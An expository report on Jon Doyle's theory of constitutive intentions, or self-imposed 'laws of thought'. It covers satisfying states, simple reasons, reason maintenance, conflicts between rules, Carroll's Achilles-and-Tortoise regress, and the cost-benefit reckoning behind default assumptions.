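# Constitutive intentions: rules an agent sets for its own reasoning

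## What a constitutive intention is

A constitutive intention is a rule about an agent's own mental makeup that the agent always and immediately follows until it abandons the rule. For example, a person follows such a rule if they automatically believe what a colleague says unless somebody has contradicted it. The computer scientist Jon Doyle introduced the term in *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government* (1988), as part of a theory of agents that choose how they reason as well as how they act. He also calls these rules "laws of thought".

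The phrase "laws of thought" traditionally referred to logic, which Doyle thinks is a poor candidate for the rules that a mind follows automatically. Full logical deduction is beyond any machine. Even a principle as obvious as modus ponens (from p and "if p then q", conclude q) causes trouble, because an agent that applied it as often as it could would have to accept the conclusion of every long chain of inferences, however far from obvious. Doyle also adopts the philosopher Gilbert Harman's point that much automatic inference is not logical. "If today is Tuesday, tomorrow is Wednesday" comes more readily to most people than most tautologies do, and the stock of such inferences varies between cultures. So Doyle makes laws of thought local and individual. Each agent has its own, some from its culture and some that it has adopted for itself.

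Doyle treats an agent's mental state at any instant as a set of attitudes, chiefly beliefs, desires and intentions. Reasoning moves the agent from one set to the next, and the agent's history is the sequence of these sets. A rule is an intention, so it is one of these attitudes, and the agent can acquire or lose it much as it acquires or loses a belief. Most of the theory's peculiarities follow from this.

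### Three distinctions among intentions

Doyle classifies intentions in three ways. A standing intention is a policy that the agent constantly obeys until it abandons the policy, while a singular intention, the ordinary kind, lapses once the agent has carried it out. An intention is routine if the agent can satisfy it directly with one of its basic actions or skills, and problematic if carrying it out takes thought. It is constitutive if it concerns only the agent's own structure, and environmental if it concerns the surroundings or the agent's relation to them. Of the examples below, only Pascal's wager is Doyle's; the others are added for illustration.

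| Duration | Execution | Object | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Routine | Constitutive | Whenever I believe it is Tuesday, believe that tomorrow is Wednesday |
| Standing | Problematic | Constitutive | Keep my political opinions consistent with one another |
| Singular | Routine | Constitutive | Stop assuming that the shop is open, now that I have seen the "closed" sign |
| Singular | Problematic | Constitutive | Come to believe in God (Pascal's wager) |
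| Standing | Routine | Environmental | Lock the front door whenever I leave |
| Standing | Problematic | Environmental | Keep the household within its budget |
| Singular | Routine | Environmental | Switch off the kitchen light |
| Singular | Problematic | Environmental | Find a flat near the new job |

Strictly, the laws of thought are the intentions in the top row, which are the standing and routine intentions about the agent's own structure. Doyle shortens this to "constitutive intentions", and the rest of this report uses the short form.

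The boundaries depend partly on the agent. Discounting a result from a tiny sample may be routine for a trained statistician, while a newcomer has to work out each time whether the sample is too small. The word "strictly" also excludes some rules that seem to be about the mind. "Believe only what is true" is environmental, because compliance depends on how the world is. "Hold no belief without at least one other belief in its support" is constitutive, because compliance depends only on the agent's attitudes.

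An earlier paper, *Admissible State Semantics for Representational Systems* (Doyle 1983), explains why this restriction is worth making. It separates things to which an agent's representations merely refer, such as diseases and geological formations, from things within the agent that it can directly access and change. An agent with a false description of a rock formation can only correct the description, but if the description is of its own structure, it can also change the structure to make the description true. An agent can therefore always act at once on a rule about its own attitudes, provided it really does have that kind of access to itself. Doyle acknowledges that the philosopher Hilary Putnam and others doubt whether anyone can grasp even their own beliefs in this way. His reply covers artificial agents, whose designers can build the access in, but it is less clear how far it extends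 to people.

Pascal's wager is an example of what the definition excludes. Blaise Pascal treated belief in God as a bet. If God exists, belief brings infinite gain and doubt brings infinite loss. If God does not exist, the believer forgoes a finite amount of pleasure, f. Unless Pascal judges God's existence impossible, the expected utility of belief is +∞ and that of doubt is −∞, so finite quantities like f make no difference.

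Pascal's wager ends in an intention to come to believe, which is constitutive because it concerns his own state of mind. It is singular, because once he believes there is nothing left to carry out. It is also problematic, because seeing that a belief would be beneficial does not produce the belief. Pascal advised unbelievers who wanted to believe to start by behaving as believers do. One could object that faith has to be maintained, so the intention is really a standing one, but Doyle's classification of it as singular fits the wager as Pascal framed it, as a single decision.

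Doyle's more everyday example is closer to a law of thought. Every morning he packs his car on the assumption that it will start, without checking. He could reconsider that assumption each day, or he could decide once and keep the answer as a standing, routine rule.

### Satisfying states

Doyle describes a possible world as a pair W = (S, E), where S is the agent's internal state and E is the state of its environment. A proposition is a set of such worlds. The meaning of an intention x, written ι(x), is the proposition that the agent intends to make true. For "lock the front door", it is the set of worlds in which the door is locked. The operation i keeps only the internal part of a proposition, so i(ι(x)) is the set of internal states that occur in some world in ι(x). A constitutive intention x is satisfied exactly when the agent's internal state is in i(ι(x)), whatever the state of the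 environment.

Write I* for the set of all possible constitutive intentions. Then a set of attitudes X is satisfying when

X ∈ i(ι(x)) for every x ∈ X ∩ I*.

In words, X meets the condition that each constitutive intention *in X* imposes. Doyle assumes that every actual state of the agent is satisfying.

The definition quantifies only over the rules that X contains, so a state need not satisfy any rule outside it. An agent that has never adopted the rule about Tuesdays may believe that it is Tuesday and have no view about tomorrow. So may an agent that once had the rule but has dropped it. The empty set always passes, as Doyle noted in 1983, because it contains no rules. Enlarging a set can make it harder to pass by adding rules, or easier by adding an attitude that some rule requires.

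The definition treats propositions as being about instants, although intentions properly concern stretches of time. Doyle accepts this limitation to keep the mathematics simple. The definition also applies regardless of where a rule came from. Doyle divides an agent's rules into those it started with and those that result from its later actions, which he calls legislation, and he lets legislation amend the initial rules.

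Doyle compares the result with the "reflective equilibrium" of the political philosopher John Rawls, a condition in which a person's principles and particular judgements agree. He says that states that satisfy their own rules have "something of" that character, since the principles are in the state and the rest of the state conforms to them. The comparison is only partial, because Rawls was describing the outcome of a process in which someone revises principles and judgements in the light of each other. Doyle's test checks only the fit, so a state can pass it without any reflection, or because it contains no principles at all. Elsewhere in the 1988 report, Doyle remarks that the Buddha's nirvana, which the Buddha taught people to reach by abandoning all desires, is one reflective equilibrium and that there may be others. The empty set is a formal analogue of nirvana, since it agrees perfectly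 with itself, but it is no use to an agent that has to act. Satisfaction measures only coherence between an agent and its own rules, so an agent can satisfy its rules even if they are foolish.

### Conditional attitudes and simple reasons

Many constitutive intentions have the form "whenever such-and-such is the case in my mind, hold attitude x". Doyle calls these conditional attitudes. A set X satisfies one if the enabling condition fails in X or x belongs to X. The attitude x can be of any type. "If it's Tuesday, this must be Belgium" yields a belief, "the fruit salad will be fine, if it doesn't have grapefruit" a desire, and "since it's raining, I'll take my umbrella" an intention.

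The enabling condition is a fact about the agent's state, and for a machine to follow the rule automatically the machine must be able to compute whether the condition holds. Artificial intelligence gets a long way with conditions of the simplest sort, which check whether particular attitudes are present or absent. A simple reason is a conditional attitude with a condition like that. It has a set A of attitudes that must be present, a set B of attitudes that must be absent, and a conclusion c, and Doyle reads it "A without B gives c". In symbols, X satisfies the simple reason when

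if A ⊆ X and B ∩ X = ∅, then c ∈ X.

Reason maintenance systems work mainly with simple reasons. These systems are programs that record the grounds for each conclusion they draw, so that they can withdraw a conclusion when its grounds no longer hold.

*Some Theories of Reasoned Assumptions* (Doyle, 1983) gives a fuller theory that explains the motive for such rules. An agent often has to act before it knows enough, and it may prefer having some view on a question to having none. The rule "A without B gives c" expresses that preference. In circumstances A, the agent takes c as its working answer unless B turns up. In 1983 Doyle interpreted these rules as desires about one's own opinions. By 1988 he interpreted them as intentions, which is a stronger reading because an agent can have a desire without satisfying it but always follows a law of thought.

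The rule requires only that B be absent from the agent's state. The agent need not have ruled B out, and B need not conflict with anything the agent believes. Two well-known formalisms of 1980, Raymond Reiter's default logic and the nonmonotonic logic that Doyle had developed with Drew McDermott, used a consistency test here. They allowed a conclusion if it was consistent to suppose that no exception held. Doyle came to regard both as mistaken translations of the rule, which requires only checking whether an item is on a list. That is easy, while checking consistency can be very hard. Doyle (1994) was still making this complaint in *Reasoned Assumptions and Rational Psychology*, objecting that theories of thinking owed too much to "logical epistemology", which phrased the problem as one about operations on logically stated beliefs.

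A small example makes the definitions concrete. Take four attitudes:

- a: the belief that a refereed paper reports this result
- b: the belief that the result failed to replicate
- c: the belief that the result holds
- r: the rule "given a, and without b, hold c"

These four have 16 subsets. Eight of them do not contain r, and since r is the only rule in the example, all eight are satisfying. That includes {a}, the state of somebody who has seen the paper, knows of no failed replication and draws no conclusion. Such a person breaks no rule of their own. The other eight do contain r:

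| Held along with r | Does r call for c? | Satisfying? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | No, a is absent | Yes |
| a | Yes | **No**, c is missing |
| b | No, a is absent | Yes |
| c | No, a is absent | Yes |
| a, b | No, b is present | Yes |
| a, c | Yes | Yes, c is present |
| b, c | No, a is absent | Yes |
| a, b, c | No, b is present | Yes |

So 15 of the 16 subsets are satisfying, and {a, r} alone is not.

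Some of the 15 sets look odd. In {b, c, r}, the agent believes that the result holds and that it failed to replicate, but has no paper to cite. The rule r permits this because it specifies when the agent must hold c but doesn't limit when it may. Doyle's 1983 theory handles unsupported attitudes with a separate test, which an attitude passes if it was present at the start or follows from the initial attitudes by a chain of applicable reasons. That test concerns how an agent gets from an illegal set like {a, r} to a legal one, and is not part of the definition of a satisfying state.

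The example also shows that a set can satisfy its rules even if a subset or superset of it does not. The set {a, r} fails, but removing r gives {a} and adding b gives {a, b, r}, both of which pass. An agent can come to satisfy its rules by learning something, concluding something, or giving something up, including the rule itself.

### A rule that no state can contain

Simple reasons can only require an agent to hold more attitudes. As Doyle noted in 1983, the set of all possible attitudes satisfies every simple reason because it contains every conclusion. Prohibitions need a different form, which Doyle gives in *Admissible State Semantics*. An element d may carry the condition that it never occurs together with any member of a set A. A set X then satisfies d when X ∩ A = ∅.

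A can contain d itself. If A = {d}, the condition on X is that d is not in X, and the rule amounts to "this rule is absent". Any state that contains d violates the rule. The rule resembles the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") but leads to no contradiction, because plenty of states without d satisfy it.

Doyle's 1988 report allows for elements whose condition no state can satisfy. The rule "this rule is absent" is a subtler case. Every state without the rule meets its condition, but no state can both contain the rule and meet its condition. Doyle regards this difference between satisfying a condition and satisfying the conditions one contains as the central idea of the formalism. The opposite rule, "this rule is present", restricts nothing, because every state that contains it satisfies it and states that lack it don't have to. This is a first sign of how hard it will be to write a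 rule that protects itself from removal.

### The fixed part and the variable part

In *Mental Constitutions and Limited Rationality*, Doyle (1989) divides an agent's constitution, meaning all the restrictions on which states it can be in, into a fixed part and a variable part. The variable part is the agent's constitutive intentions, which it may adopt or abandon. The most important form of the fixed part is the constitutive logic, which sets the minimum consistency and completeness that every state must have. A legal state meets the constitutive logic and satisfies every constitutive intention it contains.

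Doyle uses the word "logic" broadly, for a construction borrowed from the logician Dana Scott. It needs only a set of items, a list of which finite collections of items are consistent, and a relation of entailment between consistent collections and single items. Under its axioms, any part of a consistent collection is consistent, every item is consistent on its own, and adding what a collection entails never makes it inconsistent. Collections also entail their own members, and entailment is transitive. A state conforms to the logic if it is consistent and closed, where "closed" means it contains everything its members entail.

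Ordinary logic fits this description, and so do much weaker systems. One might forbid only collections that contain both a statement and its explicit negation. The weakest counts every collection as consistent and lets a collection entail only its own members, so every set of attitudes conforms to it. The logic may cover desires and intentions as well as beliefs.

The empty collection may entail some items. Because every state is closed, every state contains those items, and they form what Doyle describes as an unchangeable background to the agent's reasoning. They need not be truisms. For example, a designer could build an agent that believes, in every state, that its memory is fallible, and the agent could not remove this belief by reasoning. An adopted rule is not part of this background, however firmly the agent holds it, because some legal states do not contain it.

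An example from Doyle's 1983 theory shows that the two parts do different jobs. An agent has two rules: assume that a Republican is not a pacifist unless you believe that he is, and assume that a Quaker is a pacifist unless you believe that he is not. The agent then learns that Richard Nixon is both a Republican and a Quaker. Having no opinion on Nixon's pacifism now violates both rules. Either opinion satisfies both, because it follows one rule and is the exception to the other. Doyle concludes that the agent can choose between two coherent sets of beliefs. But the rules alone also allow the agent to believe both that Nixon is a pacifist and that he is not, since each belief is the exception to the rule that calls for the other. The agent is kept out of that state only by a constitutive logic that treats the two beliefs as inconsistent.

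Doyle wrote in 1989 that rules with nonmonotonic conditions cannot be put into the logic, though that would be tidier. In 1988 he had left open whether some logic could always reproduce the states that a given set of rules allows. A condition is nonmonotonic if learning more can remove the ground for a conclusion. The standard example is a default rule, such as r, which supplies an answer in the absence of contrary information.

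The refereed-paper example proves the point. In any logic of Scott's kind, the overlap of two conforming states also conforms. It is consistent because it is part of a consistent set, and anything its members entail is in both original states and therefore in the overlap. Now take the states {a, b, r} and {a, c, r}. In one, the agent knows of the failed replication and withholds judgement, and in the other, it knows of no failure and accepts the result. Both must conform if the logic is to reproduce the effect of r. But then their overlap, {a, r}, must also conform, and that is the one set that r excludes.

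Some rules can be expressed in the logic without loss. If r were just "given a, hold c", with no exception, it could be expressed by having a and r together entail c. Reason maintenance systems also keep lists of forbidden combinations, known as nogoods, which can be defined as inconsistent in the logic. Doyle showed in 1983 that when an agent's simple reasons have no exceptions, they lead from any starting set to exactly one supported outcome. With defaults there may be two, as in the Nixon example, or none.

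A designer could still put a default in the fixed part by imposing it on all states as a condition separate from the logic, which Doyle allows. The default would then apply even in states without the rule, and the agent could no longer drop it. Doyle keeps defaults among the adopted rules because they are naturally local. Each applies where the agent holds it, and the agent can add or remove one without rebuilding the rest.

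The designer sees the constitution as a single description of every state the agent could occupy, much like a database's integrity constraints. The agent sees it change over time as rules are added and removed. Doyle reconciles these views by letting the agent choose which rules are in its state, while the designer's description fixes what every possible rule requires.

### Rules about changes

The constitutive intentions described so far restrict the state that contains them. Others restrict the change from one state to the next. Doyle calls a change from S_t to S_{t+1} satisfying when it satisfies every constitutive intention in S_t, so the rules in the present state limit which state may come next.

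Artificial intelligence had many such rules before Doyle described them in these terms. A production rule, the basic instruction in many expert systems of the period, has the form "if the current state has this property, add these items and delete those". In a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at once, a similar rule sets each cell's next value from its present value and those of its neighbours.

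Rules about changes can remove something from a state, which simple reasons cannot do. We can add a rule w to the earlier example: "if b is present now, c is absent from the next state". Suppose an agent has accepted the result on the strength of the paper, so its state is {a, c, r, w}, and then reads of the failed replication. Its state becomes {a, b, c, r, w}. This state is legal, because r allows c to be present and w restricts only the next state. Under w, the agent must then drop c and move to {a, b, r, w}, where it still has the paper and the failed replication but no longer accepts the result. The new state also satisfies r, because b is present.

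An agent's next state must therefore satisfy both the present state's rules about changes and its own rules about states. Satisfying all of them can be impossible. If one rule in the present state adds c and another deletes it, no next state can satisfy both, so the agent needs a way to rank or postpone its rules.

The two kinds of rule also differ in what happens when the agent drops them. A rule about states stops applying in any state that lacks it, but a rule about changes belongs to the state the agent is leaving, so it still governs the step in which the agent drops it. For example, an agent may move from {a, b, c, r, w} to a state without w, but w still requires the new state to lack c. The rule w does not forbid its own removal, although another rule about changes might.

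## How the rules are carried out and what happens when they conflict

In Doyle's account, an agent carries out its plans by repeatedly selecting an intention, selecting a method for it, and acting. When the intention concerns the agent's own attitudes, acting means moving to a new state, which has to be legal. The intended change alone may not produce a legal state. For example, an agent that must hold one belief exactly when it lacks another can't acquire the second without losing the first, even if it didn't intend that loss.

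Doyle calls these further, unintended changes accommodation, and they are how an agent carries out its rules about states. The agent does not have to notice a rule and decide to apply it, because any step it takes must end in a state that satisfies the rule. Doyle pointed out in 1989 that this automatic part of reasoning happens whether or not it is worthwhile at the time.

Write x for the selected intention and S_t for the present state. The candidates for the next state are

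Γ_t = {S : S is legal, and the step from S_t to S satisfies x}.

This set is usually much too large. An agent that intends to adopt the belief y could move to {y}, if that is a legal state, and forget all its other beliefs. Programs that plan actions in the outside world face a similar difficulty, known as the frame problem. What an action changes can be stated in a few lines, but listing everything it leaves unchanged would take endless detail. The planning program STRIPS (1971) avoided this by making only the additions and deletions listed for an action and keeping everything else the same. Philosophers who recommend the same policy for beliefs call it conservatism.

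### Which change is smallest

Doyle defines conservatism using a relation between possible successor states, "X is at least as close to the present state as Y". The relation must be reflexive and transitive, but it may leave some pairs unranked. A change is conservative if it leads to a member of Γ_t and no other member is strictly closer to the present state. The definition has little content until someone specifies what makes one state closer than another. For instance, if all states are equally close, every change is conservative.

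One natural measure compares sets of differences. The set S_t △ X contains everything that the agent adds or drops in moving from S_t to X. Then X is at least as close as Y when

S_t △ X ⊆ S_t △ Y.

In the refereed-paper example, a is the belief that a refereed paper reports a result, b that the result failed to replicate, and c that the result holds, while r is the rule "given a, and without b, hold c". Suppose the agent is in the state {r}, with the rule but no opinions, and intends to add a. Adding a alone gives {a, r}, the one illegal set. Seven legal sets contain a, and three of them are minimal:

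| New state | Unintended change | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| {a, c, r} | Add c | Accepts the result |
| {a, b, r} | Add b | Assumes that a replication failed |
| {a} | Drop r | Abandons the rule |

Each of the other four makes at least two unintended changes, including one or more of those in the table.

Minimal change therefore does not favor keeping a rule. An agent always follows a law of thought until it abandons that law, but by this measure abandoning r is as good a repair as following it. Assuming b is just as good, even though the agent would be inventing a failed replication to avoid drawing a conclusion.

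Doyle also considers counting the differences, which Harman calls the Simple Measure. The three repairs still tie, and with more rules counting can give a worse result. Suppose the agent also has a rule q, "given a, and without b, believe that the paper's method is sound", and again intends to add a. Adding both conclusions, dropping both rules, or following one rule and dropping the other would each make two unintended changes. Assuming b makes only one, because b is the exception to both rules, so the invented failure is the unique best repair by this count.

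Doyle's general objection is that such measures treat all attitudes alike, and would give up an eternal truth as readily as a rumour. Preferences have to decide what to give up, and these can be the designer's or the agent's. One of his early programs resolved contradictions by abandoning as few beliefs as it could, a preference that was its designer's and that the program did not represent. Doyle thinks it more natural for an agent to use its own preferences about what to believe, as people do when they trust Newton's laws over a neighbour's gossip. He calls this rational accommodation.

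In the example, if the agent prefers keeping r to dropping it, and prefers not to believe in a failed replication without evidence, only {a, c, r} remains. An agent might judge the candidates by its current preferences or by those it would have afterwards, but here both give the same result. The agent keeps the rule because it prefers to, and that preference is another attitude it could lose.

### Beliefs that have lost their support

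The agent is now in {a, c, r} and reads about a failed replication. Adding b gives {a, b, c, r}, which is legal without further change, so a conservative agent keeps accepting the result. That seems wrong, because it accepted the result only in the absence of b. Rule w from the previous section, "if b is present now, c is absent from the next state", would remove c, but the agent would need a similar rule for every default. A reason maintenance system instead requires every belief to have a reason that currently applies.

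Doyle's *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection* (1980) describes such a system as part of a program that reasons about its own reasoning. A belief is "in" if it has at least one valid reason and "out" if it has none. A belief that is out isn't necessarily false, since a statement and its negation can both be out. Each reason is a simple reason. The program never deletes a belief directly. It adds reasons, and the system works out which beliefs they now support.

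Doyle's example is an office scheduling program. It assumes that a meeting is on Wednesday unless there is a reason to think otherwise, and a rule about regular commitments then puts the meeting at 1 p.m. But something else is already scheduled then, so another rule produces the conclusion that the meeting is not on Wednesday. The system therefore withdraws the assumption, along with the belief about 1 p.m. that depended on it. If that conclusion later loses its support, the system restores the assumption. In the same way, c goes out when b comes in, and returns if the report of the failed replication turns out to be mistaken. If the agent had an independent reason for c, such as a proof, c would stay in throughout.

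The reasons also must not be circular. Suppose a program is given X + Y = 4. It has grounds for X = 1 and infers Y = 3. It then loses those grounds, acquires separate grounds for Y = 3, and infers X = 1 from that. Finally, it loses the separate grounds. Each belief's only remaining reason is the other belief. Keeping both satisfies all the rules, and minimal change would keep both. Doyle's system drops both, because it requires each belief to have a chain of reasons that never relies on that belief.

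In *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, Doyle (1992) calls the demand for satisfactory reasons the foundations approach to changing one's mind. The rival coherence approach lets an agent keep a belief as long as it fits with the agent's other beliefs. The foundations approach gives the better answer about the failed replication, but it requires the agent to keep records of its reasons. Doyle observed that acting on what one has learned is much easier than recalling why one learned it. An agent that demanded support for its beliefs after losing its records would have to give up beliefs it had acquired for good reasons.

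Tracing the consequences of every change also takes effort. For large plans, *Rational Distributed Reason Maintenance for Planning and Replanning of Large-Scale Activities* (Doyle and Wellman, 1990) proposed revising a part only when the expected benefit justifies finding and revising it. This is sensible for plans, but a rule is no longer a law of thought if the agent applies it only when the expected benefit is large enough.

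### Rules that defeat themselves

The demand for support makes some rules unworkable. One example is the simple reason s, "hold c if c is absent". The state {s} violates s, but {c, s} satisfies it because c is present, so a state that contains s must also contain c to satisfy it. In a reason maintenance system, however, s supports c only while c is out. If c has no other reason, it should be in exactly when it is out, and no assignment works. The rule "this rule is absent", discussed earlier, could not belong to any legal state. A legal state can contain s, but only together with c, which s does not support when c is in.

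Doyle's remedy makes every reason open to challenge. When the program records a reason, it also creates a belief J that the reason exists, and lists J among the beliefs that must be in for the reason to apply. It assumes J unless it has a reason to think J has been defeated. If s causes trouble, the program defeats the corresponding J, and s stops supporting anything. The program never has to erase a reason, and it keeps a record of why it stopped using this one. However, the impossible demand remains until the program finds grounds for defeating J.

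A milder kind of loop has more than one solution. If an agent assumes p in the absence of q, and q in the absence of p, it can support either belief but not both. The conflict over Nixon's pacifism is of this kind. Doyle wrote in 1994 that his reason maintenance system of 1976 was perhaps the first rigorous treatment of such cases, in which the reasoner must choose between two conclusions while keeping both rules. The system did not supply good grounds for the choice. The 1980 design allowed the program to deliberate about it, but the working version chose at random.

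### When rules about changes conflict

Rules about changes can conflict more directly. The example could also include a rule v, "if a is present now, c is present in the next state". In the state {a, b, c, r, v, w}, v would then require the next state to contain c, while w would require it not to. Each rule about changes allows some set of next states, and a step can satisfy all the rules only if those sets share a state. Production rules list items to add and delete, so a quick check is whether any item is on both the combined list of additions and the combined list of deletions. Passing this check does not guarantee a legal step, because the resulting state might still be illegal.

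Doyle considers conflicts between intentions more common but less serious than conflicts between beliefs, because they often arise only when the intentions don't specify when to act. Someone who intends to visit the bank and the dentist has conflicting intentions if both visits are to happen now, but not if the bank comes first. Doyle therefore allows constitutive priorities, which postpone some rules about changes by applying them to a later state, usually an unspecified one.

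A postponed rule can end up never taking effect. Suppose w has priority over v. The agent drops c and moves to {a, b, r, v, w}, but it still believes b, so w takes priority again at the next step. The agent can act on v only after it stops believing b. If it has also stopped believing a by then, perhaps because the journal has retracted the paper, v's condition no longer holds and v never takes effect.

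If priorities don't resolve a conflict, the agent can choose the consistent subset of rules that it most prefers. Weighing all its preferences at every step would defeat the purpose of having automatic rules, so Doyle sets aside a small group of constitutive preferences, which concern the agent's own states and actions and which it always satisfies. These must be simple enough to make the choice easy, and they must not conflict with one another. If an agent preferred v to w, w to a third rule, and the third rule to v, it would have no best choice among them. Doyle relies on the constitutive logic, a fixed part of the agent's constitution, to exclude such sets of preferences, and suggests that the agent could check each new constitutive preference against the existing ones before adopting it.

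Production systems, which are programs built from production rules, are the standard case. Several rules may apply at once, so designers add "conflict resolution" rules meant to leave exactly one. These typically select a rule by its position in a master list, by how specific its condition is, or by how recently it became applicable. In the example, selecting by position would favour whichever of v and w the designer put first. Selecting by specificity would not resolve the conflict, because one condition mentions only a and the other only b, but it would favour w if w's condition were "a and b".

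Recency favours w if the agent read the paper first and then heard of the failed replication. If it learned these in the opposite order, recency favours v, and the agent accepts the result. But the order in which someone reads two reports is usually not evidence of which is right. Criteria like recency make the next step definite and easy to find, but whether that step is good depends on how well the criteria match the subject.

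### Following a rule without consulting it

If an agent needs a rule to tell it when to apply w, it may need another to tell it when to apply that one. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), turned this kind of regress into a short comic dialogue. The Tortoise accepts two statements from a proof in Euclid:

- A: If two things both equal a third thing, they also equal each other.
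- B: Two sides of a particular triangle both equal a third length.

The Tortoise does not yet accept the conclusion, Z, that the two sides are equal, and it challenges Achilles to use logic to make it do so. Achilles asks it to grant C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C and has him write it down, but points out that somebody could accept A, B and C and still not accept Z. So Achilles needs D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. He then needs E for the same reason. When the narrator returns some months later, they have written down about a thousand steps and the Tortoise still has not accepted Z.

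Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise is now a classic of the philosophy of logic, but nobody replied to it in his lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction to it, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. Philosophers still disagree about its moral. Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, took its moral to be that learning to infer is "learning to do something", not just learning how propositions are related.

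Suppose an agent stores the rule r, "given a, and without b, c is the right conclusion", only as a belief. It believes a and has no opinion on b. To reach c it has to use the stored belief, and if using a belief always requires a further belief about how to use it, the agent faces the Tortoise's regress. A constitutive intention avoids this regress because it limits which states the agent can occupy. No legal state contains a and r but neither b nor c, so an agent in a legal state with a and r but not b already has c and needs no further belief to reach it.

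Like C in the notebook, r is an item in the agent's state, but its presence there is distinct from its effect on the state. The agent can add or remove r, while the meaning function ι fixes what r requires, and the agent's construction guarantees that its states comply. Philosophers' notation for patterns of reasoning makes a similar separation. In *Reasons as Premises* (2015), an arrow leads from the beliefs that p and that if p then q to the belief that q. The arrow stands for a move between attitudes, and writing it as a third belief would only create the need for another arrow.

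Doyle's reason maintenance system has both parts. When the scheduling program infers that the meeting is at 1 p.m., it lists the rule about Wednesday meetings among its grounds, much as Achilles wrote down C. The program can therefore examine the rule later and reject it. But the system applies the recorded reason without requiring a further premise. Likewise, the belief J that makes a reason open to challenge rests on a plain reason that has no such belief of its own. The regress shows that at every step the agent must apply something without first checking whether it may. It does not show which rules must be automatic, because any particular rule can be open to inspection.

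### Obvious steps with unobvious results

Automatic rules can also trigger one another. Doyle takes the objection to modus ponens mentioned earlier from Harman, and it applies equally to everyday implications that are "immediate", Harman's term for those that are obvious without further reasoning. One example is the rule "if a day is a Tuesday, the next day is a Wednesday", with its counterparts for the other days. Each application is trivial, yet most people have to calculate to find that a hundred days after a Tuesday is a Thursday. If these rules applied to every date, and all the agent's states had to satisfy them, the agent would already hold that answer and the weekday of every later date.

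The same problem is worse in logic. In standard presentations of propositional logic, modus ponens and a few simple axiom patterns are enough to prove every tautology. An agent that believed all the axioms and always followed modus ponens would therefore believe every tautology, however complicated.

Doyle formalises immediate implications in two ways, either as a fixed part of the constitutive logic or as constitutive intentions that vary from state to state. In both versions, a legal state that contains the starting point of a chain and all the rules along the way must also contain the chain's conclusion. The second version restricts the chains to rules that the agent holds, but these can still generate too many conclusions if the agent chooses the wrong rules.

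A finite list of particular rules is manageable. A thousand simple reasons without exceptions can add at most a thousand conclusions, one each. Exceptions make it harder to find a supported state. General rules such as modus ponens apply to unlimited numbers of statements, so they remove the limit on the number of conclusions.

An agent can still automate a general rule by making it a rule about how one state leads to the next. The weekday rule becomes "if the latest date whose weekday I now know is a Tuesday, the next state also contains the belief that the following day is a Wednesday", and similarly for the other days. The agent obeys the rule at every step, but it needs a hundred steps to reach the hundredth day and can drop the rule before then. The drawback is that its states along the way are incomplete, because they contain premises whose obvious consequences it has not yet drawn.

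## When it pays an agent to adopt a rule for its own thinking

Whether a rule is worth having depends on what it saves and what its mistakes cost. Doyle works this out for his habit of packing his car each morning on the assumption that it will start. Let p be the chance that the car works, b the benefit he gets if it does, c the cost of packing and starting it, and C the much larger cost of checking the engine, electrical system and transmission. He compares two policies:

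| | Car works | Car does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that it works | b − c | −c − C |
| Check first | b − C | −C |

If he assumes that the car works and is wrong, he has packed it for nothing and still has to look for the fault, so he pays both costs. The expected values are:

- Assume: p(b − c) + (1 − p)(−c − C) = pb − c − (1 − p)C
- Check: p(b − C) + (1 − p)(−C) = pb − C

Subtracting the second from the first leaves pC − c, so assuming pays when

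pC > c.

The benefit b cancels because he gets it under either policy whenever the car works. If checking takes 20 minutes and packing and starting takes 1, he does better to assume that the car works whenever p exceeds 0.05. So the assumption would be reasonable even if the car failed nine mornings in ten, because trying to start it is itself a quick test.

The matrix entry for a driver who checks the car and finds it in order should be corrected to b − C − c, because the driver still has to pack and start the car. The condition then becomes pC > (1 − p)c, and the threshold falls slightly, to 1/21 (about 0.048).

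More seriously, the calculation leaves out any further loss from being wrong. Suppose the driver discovers the fault too late to catch a train and loses another 60 minutes. Making the assumption then saves time on average only if 20p > 61(1 − p), which means p must be above about 0.75.

Doyle uses this kind of calculation to reject two simpler theories of when to assume something. Under the first, an agent should assume anything that is probable enough. But tautologies have the highest possible probability, and most of them are not worth the effort of assuming. Under the second, an agent should assume anything that would be useful enough if true, which is wishful thinking. Doyle also allows for non-economic reasons, such as the moral judgement behind presuming people innocent until proven guilty.

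### From one assumption to a standing rule

In most systems Doyle knew, the designer had made such calculations in advance and built in the answers as default rules. He thought an agent could do the same for itself by asking whether an assumption would make much difference to what it knows, whether it will have to do the work anyway, and whether taking a position would lead to arguments that take more time than the assumption saves.

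The calculation changes with the refereed-paper rule, "accept a refereed result unless you know of a failed replication". Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher can check a result in 30 minutes, one accepted result in ten is wrong, and she loses 240 minutes when she relies on a wrong result. Compared with checking everything, the rule saves her 30 minutes per paper but loses her 24 on average, a net gain of 6. If she spends two hours deciding whether to adopt the rule, she breaks even after 20 papers. In general, if adopting a rule takes time A, each use saves time C, and errors occur at rate q and lose time L each, the rule breaks even after A/(C − qL) uses. If qL is at least as large as C, it never breaks even.

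A mistaken rule causes an error each time the agent applies it, whereas a mistaken assumption about today's car wastes only one morning. If the researcher moves to a field where 15% of results are wrong, she loses 6 minutes per paper by following the same rule. She may not notice, because the rule was meant to spare her from thinking about the matter.

She could add an exception. Suppose that a tenth of all papers have tiny samples and that these account for half the errors. If she checks those papers and accepts the rest, then out of 100 papers she accepts 90. That saves 2,700 minutes, and she loses 1,200 to the five remaining errors. Finding the sample size takes a minute per paper, or 100 minutes, so the net gain rises from 6 minutes per paper to 14. But if finding it took 10 minutes, the gain would be only 5, and the simpler rule would be better. The agent has to check whether an exception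 applies in every case, even though it prevents errors only in the cases it covers.

According to Doyle, default rules make sense when an informed guess is easier than investigating and is often right, when errors are easy to correct and have no lasting consequences, and when the true answer may well turn up later. Designers avoid defaults when they have nothing to base a guess on or when even a temporary error is dangerous. The car example meets the conditions for a default well because the driver discovers a wrong guess on turning the key, but the refereed-paper rule meets them less well because a wrong result can go undetected for years.

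Rules can also save attention. A novice with adequate instructions has to perform each step consciously and keep track of their progress, which itself takes attention. An expert does most of this automatically. Doyle thinks this conscious reasoning becomes exponentially harder as problems grow more complex, though he offers no measurements.

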